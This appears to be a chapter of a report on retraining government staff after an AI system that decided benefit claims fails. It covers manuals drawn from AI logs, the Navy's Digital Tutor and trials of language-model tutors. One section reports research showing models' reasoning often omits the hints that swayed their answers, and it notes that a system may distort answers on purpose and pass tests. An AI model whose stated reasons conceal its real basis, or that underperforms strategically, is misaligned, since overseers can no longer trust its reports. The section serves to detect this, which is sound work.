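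The log has one line for each claim. The bookkeeper's reads "average $1,000, below limit, approved" and the driver's reads "average from October $4,000, above limit, refused". Both are accurate, but they omit the phone call and the officer's reason for splitting one year and not the other. A model with only the log might infer that officers split the year when high payments last for three months. That rule fits both claims, but it would lead the model to wrongly refuse a claimant whose employer paid her arrears in three instalments.

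A new officer needs an entry more like this:

1. If the monthly payments are uneven, find out what they were for before averaging them.
2. Ask the employer when the claimant did the work, whether she is still doing it and, if not, why she stopped.
3. Count arrears in the months when she earned them.
4. If she went back to full-time work and her condition forced her to stop, treat it as a failed attempt. If the work continues, average it separately from the month it began.
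5. If the employer doesn't answer within ten days, ask the claimant for payslips. If it's still unclear, refer the claim to a senior officer.

The entry should also give the reason, that the benefit is for people who can't keep earning above the limit, and print the two claims side by side. The reason and the contrast would give an officer some chance of correctly handling a pattern that the manual doesn't cover.

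### When the stated reason isn't the real one

Suppose the incumbent system approved the bookkeeper and logged the same reason, that her average was below the limit. The reason is a good one, but it may not have produced the decision. The file might contain a note from an earlier officer who favoured approval, and the system might have approved any claim with such a note.

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls this reasoning faithful if it identifies every factor that causally affected the answer and correctly describes how those factors combined. The paper warns that a model can produce plausible legal reasoning that hides a bias it learned in training.

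Researchers usually measure faithfulness by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models this way on 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 54% for hints that played on models' tendency to agree with other people's suggestions, the kind most like the officer's note. In an earlier study that Young cites, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

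The results also depend on which text the researcher reads. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. An agency that logs only a short final reason is therefore probably keeping the less faithful part, and it would be better to store the full reasoning too. These percentages shouldn't be applied to benefit claims, because they come from exam questions with planted hints and because, as Young notes, classifying the same cases differently can move the overall rate by almost 13 percentage points. They are still far too low to justify copying logged reasons into a manual unchecked.

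The agency can check them by experiment. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with themselves, describes a test in which researchers change the factors that a model called decisive and see whether its answer changes accordingly. For the bookkeeper, the agency would raise her ordinary monthly pay until the average passed $1,500, which should turn the approval into a refusal. It would then restore her pay and delete the earlier officer's note, which should change nothing. Repeated over several hundred old claims, such edits would show what the system responds to, whatever reasons it gives. They require a working system, so an agency has to do this before an outage and not after it. (A system that distorts its answers on purpose is a different problem, and might behave well under test.)

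Even a completely faithful explanation would describe only what the system does. If the system has been wrong about arrears for five years, a faithful manual would teach the mistake. The reviewers therefore have to compare the system's behaviour with both its stated reasons and the law.

### Describing a job that people can do

An accurate account of the present process could also be useless to recruits, because the process may be one that people can't run. A system designed around thousands of software agents working in parallel has no reason to economise on checks. Suppose it runs 40 on every claim, comparing each payslip with bank records, rereading the whole medical history and searching for similar past decisions. If each check takes a person ten minutes, a claim takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. At the 260,000 claims a month in the VA standard, and 140 working hours per person, the checks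 alone would need about 12,400 people. If officers did only the six most useful checks, they would need an hour per claim and the agency would need about 1,860 people. (All of these figures except the number of claims are illustrative.)

To find those six, the agency could rerun old claims with one check switched off at a time and count how many correct decisions go wrong. It would then have to test the shortlist as a whole, since two checks may catch the same mistake, and each will look unnecessary while the other is running. Ordinary software, which the rebuilt workforce may still use, could run some of the remaining 34 checks. Dropping the others will let some errors through. The model can estimate how many, but only an official has the authority to decide how many are acceptable.

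People also need arrangements that the agents didn't. An officer who takes over a claim needs a short note on what her colleague has already established, because she can't take in the whole file instantly as an agent can. A system can reconsider every claim each night, but people need a set date to review each one. Officers get tired and disagree, so close decisions need a second reader and hard ones need a senior officer who will take them. Deadlines may have to change too. FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the VA's support tool helped cut the average processing time from 141 days to 81. If a manual kept the new deadline but recruits had to work without the tool, they would miss the deadline from their first week.

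The present process may also have no job for beginners. Trainee officers used to start with simple claims and move on to difficult ones, but a system that treats all claims alike doesn't need to sort them by difficulty. The manual's writers would have to sort them again. A model can propose all of these changes, but the agency will only find out whether they work by having a few people try the new job on real files and timing them.

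### Testing the manual

The agency can test the finished manual by having new staff use it to decide past claims and asking people who know the work to score the decisions. It should set those claims aside before the model starts writing, or the manual may contain the answers. *Law And Order* also kept its test cases separate. Its system corrected itself on one set of tax returns and was then tested on an unseen set written by certified accountants.

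The recruits would have the manual and the agency's ordinary databases, but no AI system and no experienced colleague to ask. A second group would decide the same claims with only the regulations and the old manual, to show how much the new manual adds. Most of the claims should be a random sample, because only that gives an accuracy rate to compare with the VA's 94%. The sample has to be fairly large. If recruits get 94 out of 100 claims right, their true accuracy could easily be from 87% to 97%, while with 376 right out of 400 the range narrows to about 91% to 96%. The agency should also include a group of unusual claims, like the bookkeeper's, and report those results separately.

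Paper files make poor tests of work that involves phone calls, so the scorers can withhold what the employer said and give it only to recruits who ask. A recruit who averages the bookkeeper's pay and approves her without asking reaches the right decision, but would have wrongly approved the driver too. The scorers should therefore mark the evidence each recruit sought and the reason she gave, as well as her decision. When a recruit gets something wrong, they should note whether the manual was incomplete, mistaken or unclear, or whether she misread it, so that the writers know what to fix.

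Two scorers should mark each claim separately, without knowing which manual the recruit used or what the incumbent system decided. If they often disagree, as Diggs and colleagues' reviewers did over assembly code, the agency has to settle what counts as a good decision before it can attribute poor decisions to the manual. All of this requires enough people who still know the work. *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* describes a consulting company where only one analyst had all the information needed to judge what the models had written.

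## The US Navy's Digital Tutor: what it achieved and what it needed

Faster classroom teaching alone would do little to shorten a rebuild in jobs like air traffic control. In 2007 the US Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, began work on the Digital Tutor, software that taught new sailors to run and repair ships' computer networks. They kept the beginners' computing course at its usual 16 weeks but tried to fit several years' worth of job experience into it. In a 2012 evaluation, Digital Tutor graduates were better at fixing faults than technicians who had done the job for more than nine years.

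The Digital Tutor's results are probably the strongest evidence for AI-assisted retraining, and they predate language models. But building the tutor took a large effort by human experts, which a government that had already lost its staff would find hard to repeat.

According to *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014), DARPA chose computing as the tutor's subject after reviewing technical courses across the armed forces. About 2,000 new sailors a year were taking the Navy's computing course, yet ships were still referring some 5,000 faults a year to civilian experts ashore.

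### How the tutor taught

Students practised on a small working network that ran the same software as the fleet, while the tutor tracked what they did. In one problem from the 2012 evaluation, for example, a lieutenant complains that he isn't receiving email. The mail server can't reach the workstations because somebody has added a false route to it, and the fix is to delete that route. The examiners rated this problem very hard and estimated that it would take 30 minutes to solve.

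Suppose a student meets a fault like this in training and begins by reinstalling the lieutenant's mail program. (The example is invented, but the steps follow the tutor's published design.)

1. The inference engine converts her actions into a description of the solution path she is on and what she seems to have misunderstood. Here, she seems to think that the fault is in the workstation.
2. The instruction engine uses that description to choose what she does next. It might have her stop and reflect on what she has tried, or plan an easier problem about routes before the next hard one.
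3. The conversation module questions her in writing. It might ask what she expected the reinstallation to change, or which other machines can reach the server. It rarely gives a correct answer or a direct hint, never spells out her misconception, and questions right answers as well as wrong ones.
4. If the conversation goes beyond what the software can handle, a component called the recommender summons a human mentor.

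Programmers had to build all of this by hand from maps of the subject's concepts and rules for reasoning about them. The tutor could not hold a free conversation, but it could interpret most of what students typed because computing has a specialised vocabulary.

Each topic had a fixed slot of about a week. Students who mastered a topic early got harder problems or related topics instead of moving ahead of the class. This suited the Navy, which would have struggled to place sailors who finished on arbitrary dates, but it meant the time saved would come later, on the ships. Students spent about six hours a day with the tutor and then two hours in a study hall, where a Navy instructor worked with about five of them. An outside expert often came to the last study hall of the week to answer the hardest questions.

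### The 2012 evaluation

DARPA paid the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that had not built the tutor, to evaluate it. Fletcher and Morrison, who worked there, compared three groups of 12 people: graduates of the 16-week tutored course, graduates of a 35-week course of lectures and laboratory work, and senior technicians with an average of 9.6 years in the fleet. None of them had the tutor's help during the tests, though in the practical troubleshooting they could use their own notes and reference discs, as they would on a ship. The tests therefore measured how well people worked without the tutor, which is what matters for a rebuild.

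Working in the same teams of three, the groups spent two and a half days troubleshooting and half a day finding security violations. They spent another day building a network in teams of six. Each person also had an interview with a board of experts and took a long written test.

| Measure | Tutor graduates | 35-week graduates | Senior technicians | Effect size, tutor graduates against senior technicians |
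|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting, average points per team | 132.4 | 49.5 | 70.0 | 4.19 |
| Troubleshooting, share of attempted problems solved | 74% | 38% | 52% | |
| Written knowledge test, out of about 350 | 271.5 | 164.0 | 132.1 | 3.11 |
| Interview, rated 0 to 5 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 | 1.07 |
| Security, % of possible points | 44.4 | 45.1 | 69.2 | −0.97 |
| Network design, average rating from 0 to 5 | 3.89 | 1.71 | 2.73 | 0.33 or 0.74 |

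The tutor's graduates also did less damage. *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012), an earlier report on the same tests, found that teams of tutor graduates left behind a harmful change in 14% of their attempts to fix something else, compared with 33% for the 35-week graduates and 41% for the senior technicians. This difference would matter in practice because about a fifth of the fleet's trouble reports arise from technicians' own changes.

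The graduates had started without experience, but their scores on the armed forces' general aptitude test averaged about the 81st percentile. Students in the 35-week classroom course scored slightly higher on that test, so the tutor's results don't come from having brighter students.

### How much weight the effect sizes can bear

An effect size of 4.19 is almost unheard of in research on teaching. The evaluators calculated it by comparing the total scores of four teams with those of four other teams. Each total covers dozens of problems, so good and bad luck on single problems mostly evens out, and the totals within a group lie close together. Dividing the difference between the groups by that small spread gives a large effect size. Morrison and Fletcher's 2012 report used the much wider spread of scores on individual problems and got 0.85 from the same exercise. Neither calculation is wrong,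 but neither measures how far an individual graduate stands above an individual technician, so the 4.19 does not show that the average tutor graduate would outperform practically every senior technician in the Navy.

The scores also mix skill with speed, which is itself part of competence. The tutor teams attempted 140 problems and the senior teams about 100, and the evaluators counted the problems a team never reached as zeros. On the problems they attempted, the senior teams averaged about 2.8 points out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the tutor teams.

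An earlier test avoids the problem with teams. In November 2010, 20 students who had completed the seven weeks of the tutor then available and 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course each worked alone on 15 faults. The tutored students averaged 26.6 points out of 75 and the classroom graduates 5.7, an effect size of 1.86. Many of the classroom graduates scored zero. This is better evidence that the tutor beat the classroom, but the test included no senior technicians, and 26.6 out of 75 is not an impressive score.

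The written test also measured people individually, so its effect size of 3.11 is easier to interpret, but the 12 tutor graduates in the main evaluation were unusually strong. Morrison and Fletcher gave the same test to 26 other graduates of the tutor, and the 12 scored 1.73 standard deviations higher. Either the Navy sent its best students or the draw was very lucky. On the 2012 figures, which differ slightly from the later ones, the 12 led the senior technicians by 133 points and the other 26 led them by 71. The average lead for all 38 is about 91 points, or roughly 2.5 standard deviations, which is about a third smaller in points than the 12's lead but still very large.

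Whether the senior technicians were a fair comparison is harder to say. The 2014 report describes them as the people their ships relied on most, picked by their commands as especially capable, while the 2012 report says they were meant to be representative of technicians with their experience. If the later description is right, the tutor beat the Navy's best, and if the earlier one is right, it beat the ordinary run. (The reports also disagree slightly about their average experience, 9.6 years or 9.1.)

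The tests may have been hard on the experienced technicians in two ways. The troubleshooting problems came from a database of about 20,000 reports that ships had sent ashore about problems their own technicians could not solve. This selection would tend to understate the experienced technicians' skill, since it leaves out everything they fix without help. The written test covered the whole field, including topics that a technician who had specialised on a large ship might not have worked on since training. Some of its questions came from the tutor's developer, although the evaluators and a Navy command checked them all for relevance to the job.

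None of this could plausibly reverse the result. The tutor's graduates did better on problems at every level of difficulty, and the interview board also preferred them, without knowing whether a young sailor had trained with the tutor or in the classroom. The safest reading is that 16 weeks with the tutor produced people who were at least as good as experienced technicians at the troubleshooting it taught. Nobody had measured whether they stayed that good. Morrison and Fletcher recommended testing graduates again after 12 to 18 months and tracing the tutor's effect on the fleet's work. Both would matter a great deal to an agency planning to depend on such graduates.

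### Network design and security

The network design exercise provides little evidence for or against the tutor. Fletcher and Morrison's summary gives an effect size of 0.74 in favour of the tutor's graduates over the senior technicians, but the body of their report gives 0.33. The lower figure follows from the averages and spreads they print. With only two teams in each group, the difference was not statistically significant with either figure.

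In the security exercise, the senior technicians found and fixed far more of the violations than the tutor's graduates. This difference was not statistically significant either, because there were only four teams on each side and the tutor teams' scores varied widely. But human-taught students had shown the same weakness in 2009, when DARPA tested the course it would model the software on. The students' teams averaged 23.8 points in security, compared with 37.3 for the senior technicians.

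The evaluators attribute both results to the loss of the expert who was to teach security, who had to return to his command after about two days of the course. His last-minute substitutes knew computing but were weaker in security and as tutors, and students got much of their security training as lectures. The developers therefore had no expert security tutoring to copy, and the software had the same gap.

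This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Graduates of the 35-week course, who had never used the tutor, did just as badly in the security exercise, at 45.1%. Spotting an insecure network may take years of looking at networks. On the written test's security questions, however, the 35-week graduates did about as well as the senior technicians, and the tutor's graduates trailed both by about 2.5 points out of 17. The tutor probably taught security badly, but better teaching might still not have matched nine years' experience.

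### What the tutor took to build and run

Before writing the software, the developers interviewed and observed technicians on Navy ships whom colleagues had named as experts, and looked for the problems and insights that had made them good. They then searched for civilians who were experts in some part of the field, such as routers or operating systems, and could teach one to one. Candidates gave a half-hour trial lesson to a typical student, and the developers chose 24 of them.

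These 24 instructors taught a complete 16-week course to 15 sailors, mostly one to one, and every session was recorded. Finding the instructors and running the course took about half of the project's funding. A content author, usually the person who had taught the topic, then went through the recordings with an engineer who knew the software, and they turned the lessons into questions and exercises for the Digital Tutor. They tested each segment on students and revised it until it worked.

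The human-taught course began in January 2009, and the first students to take the full 16 weeks from the software graduated in March 2012. An agency that started from nothing when its AI system failed could wait three years for the tutor to teach its first complete class, even if it found all its experts immediately. Language models might shorten the programming considerably, but they would not by themselves supply the experts.

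The tutor also needed Navy instructors in the room. They kept order, ran the study halls, taught recruits to handle physical equipment, and stepped in when the software could not follow a student. They introduced recruits to Navy customs too, partly by telling sea stories. Morrison and Fletcher warn that graduates with excellent technical skills were still novices in Navy culture and leadership, which the tutor did not teach.

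These instructors did not need to be experts, however. In 2010, students who had spent four weeks with the tutor averaged 126 points on a knowledge test, while ten of the school's instructors averaged 96. An agency might be able to staff its classrooms with people who could not have taught the course, as long as experts came in for the hardest questions.

Fletcher and Morrison say the tutor is expensive to develop and use, but worth the money. They cite an estimate that classroom training costs about 62% more per learner than the tutor, counting the seven years of on-the-job training needed to reach the same standard. The estimate holds only if tutor graduates perform as well as people with those seven years of training, and the evidence for that is the test results already discussed.

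### Evidence for both the argument and the objection

The Digital Tutor taught beginners to solve realistic faults on real systems, without help, at a level that people normally take years to reach. Similar software could therefore shorten the supervised stage of a controller's training, which takes up most of the time, as well as the coursework. Once built, the tutor could also teach many people at once without taking 24 experts away from their work.

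The way the tutor was developed strengthens the objection. Everything it taught well came from recordings of people who already knew the work. When one expert left, his subject was missing from the software. An agency that has lost all its experienced staff would have this gap in every subject, and the most convenient replacement for the missing experts would be the incumbent system.

This affects an agency less if people elsewhere do similar work. DARPA found its 24 experts among civilians, because thousands of organisations run computer networks and the skills are much the same everywhere. A government rebuilding its own computing staff could do the same. For veterans' disability claims, it could find doctors to teach recruits how to read medical evidence and lawyers who represent veterans to teach the regulations. But few people outside the department have had to combine the two to set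 a rating, so the department would need to record its own experienced staff doing this before they left.

Software can also check a student's work more easily in computing than in most desk work. After a student repairs a network, for example, the tutor can test whether email arrives. No comparable test exists for a disability rating, so a tutor for raters would need past claims whose correct outcomes somebody had established independently of the incumbent system.

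### Other tutoring systems before language models

Sherlock, a 1980s forerunner of the Digital Tutor, trained Air Force technicians to find faults in a test station for aircraft electronics. Fletcher and Morrison report that 20 to 25 hours of practice with it improved performance on difficult and rare faults about as much as four years on the job. This is probably largely because a technician may wait months for a particular rare fault to turn up at work, while a training system can present it on the first day. Claims with odd income patterns are also rare, which suggests that a rebuilding agency could save the most time in training staff to handle unusual cases. The result doesn't show that 25 hours could replace everything else a technician learns in four years.

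The Navy's sonar trainer, the Interactive Multisensor Analysis Trainer, helped submarine crews interpret what they heard. In a trial at sea, two days with a laptop version increased the area a submarine could effectively search by a factor of 10.5. This result is more persuasive than a classroom score because it measures real work. If the area is a circle around the submarine, the increase means detecting a target about three times as far away. That is still a remarkable gain from two days, but in this task a small improvement in one skill has a large effect on the outcome.

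Results like these are exceptional even among tutoring systems. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* summarises Fletcher and Kulik's 2016 review of 50 controlled evaluations, selected from more than 500 candidate reports. The median effect size was 0.66, enough to lift an average student to about the 75th percentile of a conventional class. Tutored students did better in 46 of the 50, and the improvement was statistically significant in 39. The Digital Tutor's scores were so far above the rest that the reviewers capped them to stop them distorting the average.

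A government planning a rebuild should expect an effect nearer to 0.66 than to 3 or 4. That is still about twice the 0.31 that an older review found for simpler teaching software, and it exceeds the 0.40 that another found for human tutors. Comparisons between separate reviews are loose, because the students, subjects and tests all differ. The Digital Tutor project allows a more direct comparison, because its software copied the human-taught course. Digital Tutor graduates averaged 158 points on the parts of the written test that both groups took, and the human-taught sailors averaged 144, a difference that was not statistically significant. The software roughly matched the human tutors' results, which is what it needed to do to be useful at scale.

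### What happened after the evaluation

The Department of Veterans Affairs used an 18-week version of the tutor to prepare veterans for civilian computing jobs. Fletcher (2017), in *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise*, reports that 97 of the 100 who began the course finished it. Only 4% had had computing training in the military, and 8% had studied it as civilians. The 86 who looked for work found computing jobs at an average starting salary of $73,000, about what a technician with three to five years' experience would earn. (The 2014 report calls this figure a median and says that one job-seeker had not been hired after six months.)

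The completion rate matters to a rebuild as much as the salaries do. The air traffic control academy loses about a third of its students, while nobody left the veterans' course for academic reasons. The salaries also reflect the judgement of employers, who had no stake in the tutor's success. But the course had no comparison group, and people who commit to 18 weeks of full-time study are likely to be more determined than most, so it's unclear how much of the veterans' success the tutor caused.

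The Navy signed a contract in December 2014 to use the tutor as a commercial service. According to Navy News Service, the first class of 18 graduated after 27 weeks, while the usual combination of courses took 37. This saving of about 27% is much smaller than in the evaluation, where the tutored course was less than half as long as the classroom one. The 27-week course also included computer modules and instructor-led sessions at the start, and training on the Navy's own shipboard applications at the end. A rebuilding agency should expect something similar, because even a very good tutor in the general subject would leave recruits to learn the agency's own systems.

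The Navy planned to train 800 students with the tutor over three years and to collect reports from the fleet on how they did. It's unclear whether the Navy reached that number or what the fleet thought of the graduates. Officers at the school praised the first graduates, but did so at the launch of their own programme.

In *DARPA Digital Tutor*, online notes last updated in June 2025, Matuschak concludes that the Californian company Acuitus probably built the software. Acuitus later sold computing courses aimed particularly at veterans. Some of its former staff founded Exquisitive, which appears to concentrate on early mathematics. Another company, Synthesis, says it worked with the original team on a mathematics tutor for children aged seven to ten, but Matuschak doubts that much of the original design survives in that product.

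The veterans' course comes closest to a replication, since it tried the tutor on different people in a different setting, but it used the same software and the same evaluator. A replication by an independent team that built its own tutor would be stronger evidence, but difficult to do. Matuschak finds the published design details "too scant to build on" and complains that Fletcher's later papers mostly repeat the 2014 text. The reports name the tutor's components without explaining, for example, how the instruction engine picks the next problem. A government that wanted such a tutor for disability claims would have to hire people who had built one before, or rediscover the method by trial and error on its own recruits.

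## Language models as tutors: learning gains and unaided skill

Building the Digital Tutor took 24 expert teachers and a lot of hand programming. A general language model can already explain and discuss most published subjects, so a developer can turn one into a tutor with a few pages of instructions. Researchers have tested such tutors on thousands of students, mostly with good results. But in other trials, relying on AI while learning a task could leave people worse at it than those who had no AI. Rebuilding a public workforce requires people who can work without AI.

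### How a language model becomes a tutor

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions for a tutor that prepared students for the GRE, an admissions exam for US graduate schools.

1. The student takes a practice exam. The software gives the model every question, her answer, the correct answer and the time she took.
2. Following one set of instructions, the model works out what she has misunderstood, picks the concepts that would help her most, and divides an hour among them.
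3. It writes practice problems for each concept, with answers and worked solutions. The software later marks her attempts against those answers.
4. Following a second set of instructions, the model teaches her by typed conversation. It must teach a method she can use on her own and not just hand over answers.
5. When she gets a practice problem wrong, the software asks the model to help her find the mistake.

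Nobody had to map the subject, record lessons or program a reply to each likely error. Longer instructions with detailed advice on diagnosis and teaching did not clearly help. Students learned more with the short version in a pilot and more with the long version in a later comparison, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Former GRE authors and experienced tutors still had to write the exam questions and correct answers, which the model used to plan its lessons. The model was presumably also trained on a lot of published GRE material, whereas an agency's unwritten practices aren't on the internet. A language model therefore removes most of the programming and lesson-writing, but an agency would still need past claims with trustworthy decisions.

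Problems that a model writes can also be wrong. Students could press a button to dispute an answer, and did for 2.4% of the maths problems and 0.5% of the verbal ones. With one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, they disputed about 11% of the maths problems. Dispute rates can differ from error rates because students may dispute a right answer or accept a wrong one. A new rater would probably notice fewer mistakes than these students did, because she can't check a disability rating by redoing the arithmetic.

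### An hour of tutoring for a graduate admissions exam

StudentBench randomly assigned 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 24, to one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor on a video call, or an hour of educational videos unrelated to the exam. Each participant received $50 for a session. The human tutors had either written GRE questions professionally or taught for at least five years. Before the hour, everyone took a 27-question test in maths or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. Afterwards they took another test of the same length and difficulty, with new questions and no help.

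| Difference in percentage points | Maths | Verbal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutoring compared with no tutoring | +6.9 | +5.5 | +6.2 |
| Human tutoring compared with no tutoring | +6.3 | +7.5 | +7.0 |
| AI compared with human tutoring (90% interval) | +0.9 (−1.8 to 3.6) | −2.2 (−4.3 to −0.1) | −0.6 (−2.2 to 1.0) |
| Largest difference that counts as equivalent | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

(The third row adjusts for more factors than the first two, so it doesn't exactly match the difference between them.)

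The AI tutors' advantage over no tutoring was one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. The effect size was about 0.3, less than half the 0.66 median for older tutoring systems, though the tutoring took only an hour. The students without a tutor improved too, by 7.8 points, presumably because they had reviewed their mistakes and got used to the test. So more than half of a tutored student's improvement would probably have happened without a tutor.

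The researchers wanted to show that AI and human tutors were equally good, so they used an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test can miss a real difference if the study is too small, so finding none wouldn't have shown that the tutors were equal. The researchers treated differences of up to a quarter of a standard deviation of the students' gains as unimportant, and claimed equivalence only if the whole interval for the true difference lay within that limit. The intervals for maths and for both subjects together did. The verbal interval extended to −4.3 points, beyond the limit of 3.9, so the evidence for verbal teaching is weaker. This doesn't show that AI teaches verbal material worse than maths, because a direct comparison of the two subjects was inconclusive.

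The 4-point limit is generous, because human tutoring added 7 points over no tutoring. A tutor could lose more than half of that benefit and still count as equivalent. Even the bottom of the interval for the combined result, −2.2, would mean losing only about a third. But the result rests on 140 human-tutored sessions, many of which shared the same few tutors, and a simpler analysis did not establish equivalence in either subject. Overall, AI tutors appear to have been about as good as experienced human tutors at maths, and probably not far behind them on verbal questions.

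The cheapest tutor was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google that a government could run itself. An hour with it cost less than 7 cents in computing, compared with the $75 the researchers used as the market price of a human tutor. Per point gained, it was 918 times cheaper. Its students gained an estimated 1.1 points less than the human tutors' students, with an interval of −3.9 to 1.8, so it only just passed its equivalence test. Five other AI tutors also passed, but the researchers ran 12 such tests without correcting for multiple testing, which makes it more likely that one passed by luck. They found no statistically significant difference in learning between the AI tutors, even though the most expensive, GPT-5.5 Pro, cost $21 a session.

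The only reliable way to choose an AI tutor is to test the people it has taught, because an agency that judges by the teaching material could easily pick the wrong one. In a second study, Northcutt and colleagues had 51 expert tutors compare the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems without knowing which model had written them. The experts clearly preferred some models, especially Anthropic's Opus models, but students still learned about as much from models the experts ranked low as they did from human tutors.

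StudentBench had no group that spent the hour doing GRE problems alone. Some of the 6 points may therefore come from the practice, which a good workbook could also provide.

### Trials over weeks and months

Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, come closer to that comparison with a four-week trial of Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, in English secondary schools. One group had a Medly activity of about 30 minutes each week, and the other was to spend the same time revising the same topic by any other means. On the final test, the Medly group averaged 14.0 marks out of 35 and the comparison group 11.4, an effect size of 0.33. But 31% of the 929 pupils never took the test, and more of them were from the comparison group, which could have distorted the result in either direction.

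An agency that doesn't yet trust an AI tutor could have a person check its messages before learners see them. The LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025) tried this with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. When pupils got a maths question wrong, the platform gave them a prewritten hint, a typed conversation with a human tutor, or a conversation in which Google's LearnLM model drafted every message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts, changing at most a character or two, and found only five factual errors. They most often stepped in because the model kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience.

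Pupils whose tutor had drafts from LearnLM answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those given a hint. The interval for the 5.5-point gap between the two kinds of tutoring runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true gap may be zero. The trial also can't show how LearnLM would have done alone, because pupils never saw the drafts that tutors rejected. It is more useful as evidence about staffing, since 14 of the 17 tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was being able to support several students at once. A small core of retained staff could teach more recruits in the same way.

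The best evidence on months of use comes from Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They helped university teachers of statistics, data analysis and similar subjects build AI tools for their own courses, and randomly chose which classes would get the tools a term before the others. About 7,200 students took part. The researchers compared each class's exam results with those of earlier years, using only exams that students sat without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations with students weighted equally, and by 0.26 with classes weighted equally. The interval for the first figure runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

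An effect of this size would be useful. If marks at the air traffic control academy followed a bell curve, raising every student's mark by 0.3 standard deviations would increase the pass rate from 66% to about 76%.

But an agency that has lost its staff would find this trial hard to copy. The teachers knew their subjects and their students, and many kept adjusting the tools when something went wrong. One changed the instructions several times because the AI kept giving away the answers to discussion questions. The tools ranged from coaching and exam practice to role-play, and the trial was too small to show which of them worked. Li and colleagues think the teachers' involvement explains why this trial had better results than those in which researchers imposed a single tool. If they are right, an agency with no experienced trainers should expect a smaller benefit.

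### When AI help leaves people less able alone

Other researchers have given learners an AI assistant and then taken it away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that Bastani and colleagues (2025) and Shen and Tamkin (2026) both found that some learners did worse as a result. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. The table compares each AI group with a group that had no AI.

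| Experiment | Learners | AI help | With the help | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 high-school maths students | Ordinary GPT-4 chatbot | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | The same trial | GPT-4 limited to hints | Practice scores 127% higher | No detectable difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software developers | AI assistant | No significant time saved | Test scores 17% lower |
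| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Any AI tool, used as they liked | Essays better by 0.34 standard deviations | Test scores higher by 0.28, and by 0.21 a week later |

Bastani and colleagues' trial shows that practice scores can badly mislead a trainer. Both AI groups scored far higher in practice than the students who had no AI. In the exam, one AI group did worse than those students, and the other, whose AI gave hints, showed no detectable gain over them. The hints seem to have prevented the harm seen in the first group.

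Shen and Tamkin's experiment is the closest of these to a rebuild, because it involved working adults who were learning something new for their jobs. They asked developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without, and then tested everyone without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the effect size as 0.74, which means that the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the people who had learned without AI. At the air traffic control academy, a fall of that size would cut the pass rate from 66% to about 37%. (This is only to give a sense of scale. The test was about programming, and with 52 people the true effect could be a good deal smaller.)

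Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in maths and reading experiments with 1,222 participants. AI helped at first, but people gave up sooner and did worse when they then worked without it, as *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports. Fan puts the later loss at about 0.42 standard deviations and notes that it was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

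Contractor and Reyes, at Middlebury College, gave students up to 35 minutes to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Students in a randomly chosen half of the rooms could use AI. All the students then took a short test without help, and a week later took another test and wrote a second essay, also without help. Students from the AI rooms did better on both tests and the second essay.

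Two features of this experiment may explain why AI helped. Time was limited, and both groups spent about as long on the task, so students with AI didn't finish early and learn less. They spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching. Most of them also asked the AI to explain things. The researchers classed 61% of the AI users as working with the AI, 9% as having it do the work for them, and 27% as doing both. Those who had the AI do the work handed in better essays than students without AI, but had lost that advantage a week later. There were probably fewer than ten people in this group, so the result is weak evidence.

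*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct position of one object in the puzzle for a small deduction in points, and it was never wrong. The 124 participants, all US adults with degrees, solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without the button, and then alone again. In the last round, all the groups placed objects equally accurately. The group that had faced the smallest deduction was slower, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group that had no button.

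The people who pressed the button solved puzzles more slowly afterwards than those who didn't, but this may be because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to choose help. The experiment's more useful result is that when the researchers used scores from the middle round to predict scores in the last one, they overestimated the people who had used help and underestimated those who hadn't. A supervisor who judges recruits by their work with an AI assistant would probably make the same mistake.

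### Why some help teaches and some doesn't

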